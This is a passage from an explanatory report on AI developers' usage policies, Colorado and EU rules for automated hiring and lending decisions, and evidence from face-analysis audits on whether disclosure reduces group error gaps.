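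Developers' usage policies govern what customers may do. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and insurance without human review. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision where an automated decision could materially harm someone's rights. Anthropic requires customers to have a qualified person review the output in several high-risk fields and to disclose that they use AI. In 2025 it clarified that these requirements apply to consumer-facing products and not to dealings between businesses, so it is unclear how far they apply to an employer's internal CV screening.

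All three policies rely on human review, the safeguard that did worst in experiments. A recruiter who spends ten seconds approving each of a model's choices has reviewed them, but has probably passed on any bias they contained. The developer can see the prompts that pass through its service, but not whether anyone read the CVs. Employers also can't tell from the bias scores in developers' system cards how large a gap between groups to expect, because those scores come mostly from multiple-choice questions about stereotypes.

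These policies are also acquiring legal effects. Colorado's new law exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using its output in them. A policy that allows such uses with human review, like OpenAI's, doesn't seem to meet that condition. A developer could qualify by banning these uses outright. Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require a provider to help customers if the provider has ruled out high-risk uses. This is fair to a developer that enforces its ban, but if the developer doesn't, employers will keep using the model for these decisions without documents from the company that knows most about it.

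### Has any of this reduced disparities?

No study has yet shown that any of these laws or commitments narrowed a gap between groups. The EU's duties for high-risk systems and Colorado's law have not begun to apply. Reviews of New York City's law counted audits and notices, but nobody has compared applicants' selection rates before and after July 2023. Language models' racial gaps shrank, and in many cases reversed, after the 2023 commitments. However, Gao and colleagues tested only one model from that year, and no study has linked the change to the commitments.

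The best evidence that disclosure can work comes from face-analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' products that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

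| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies that the first audit had named improved greatly, while the two it had left out were still making errors at roughly the old rates. Publicity is the most likely explanation for the difference, although nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Conditions were unusually good for auditing and fixing these products. Outsiders could buy access to them and test them on the same photographs, the right answers were known, and better training data reduced the errors without making anyone else worse off. An outsider can't test an employer's screening tool this way unless the employer or the vendor cooperates, which a law could require.

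Researchers could use the new laws to find out by comparing Colorado employers with similar ones in neighbouring states, or European lenders before and after December 2027. They would need selection rates by group from before the rules apply. Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to record these rates, and Article 4a only permits it.
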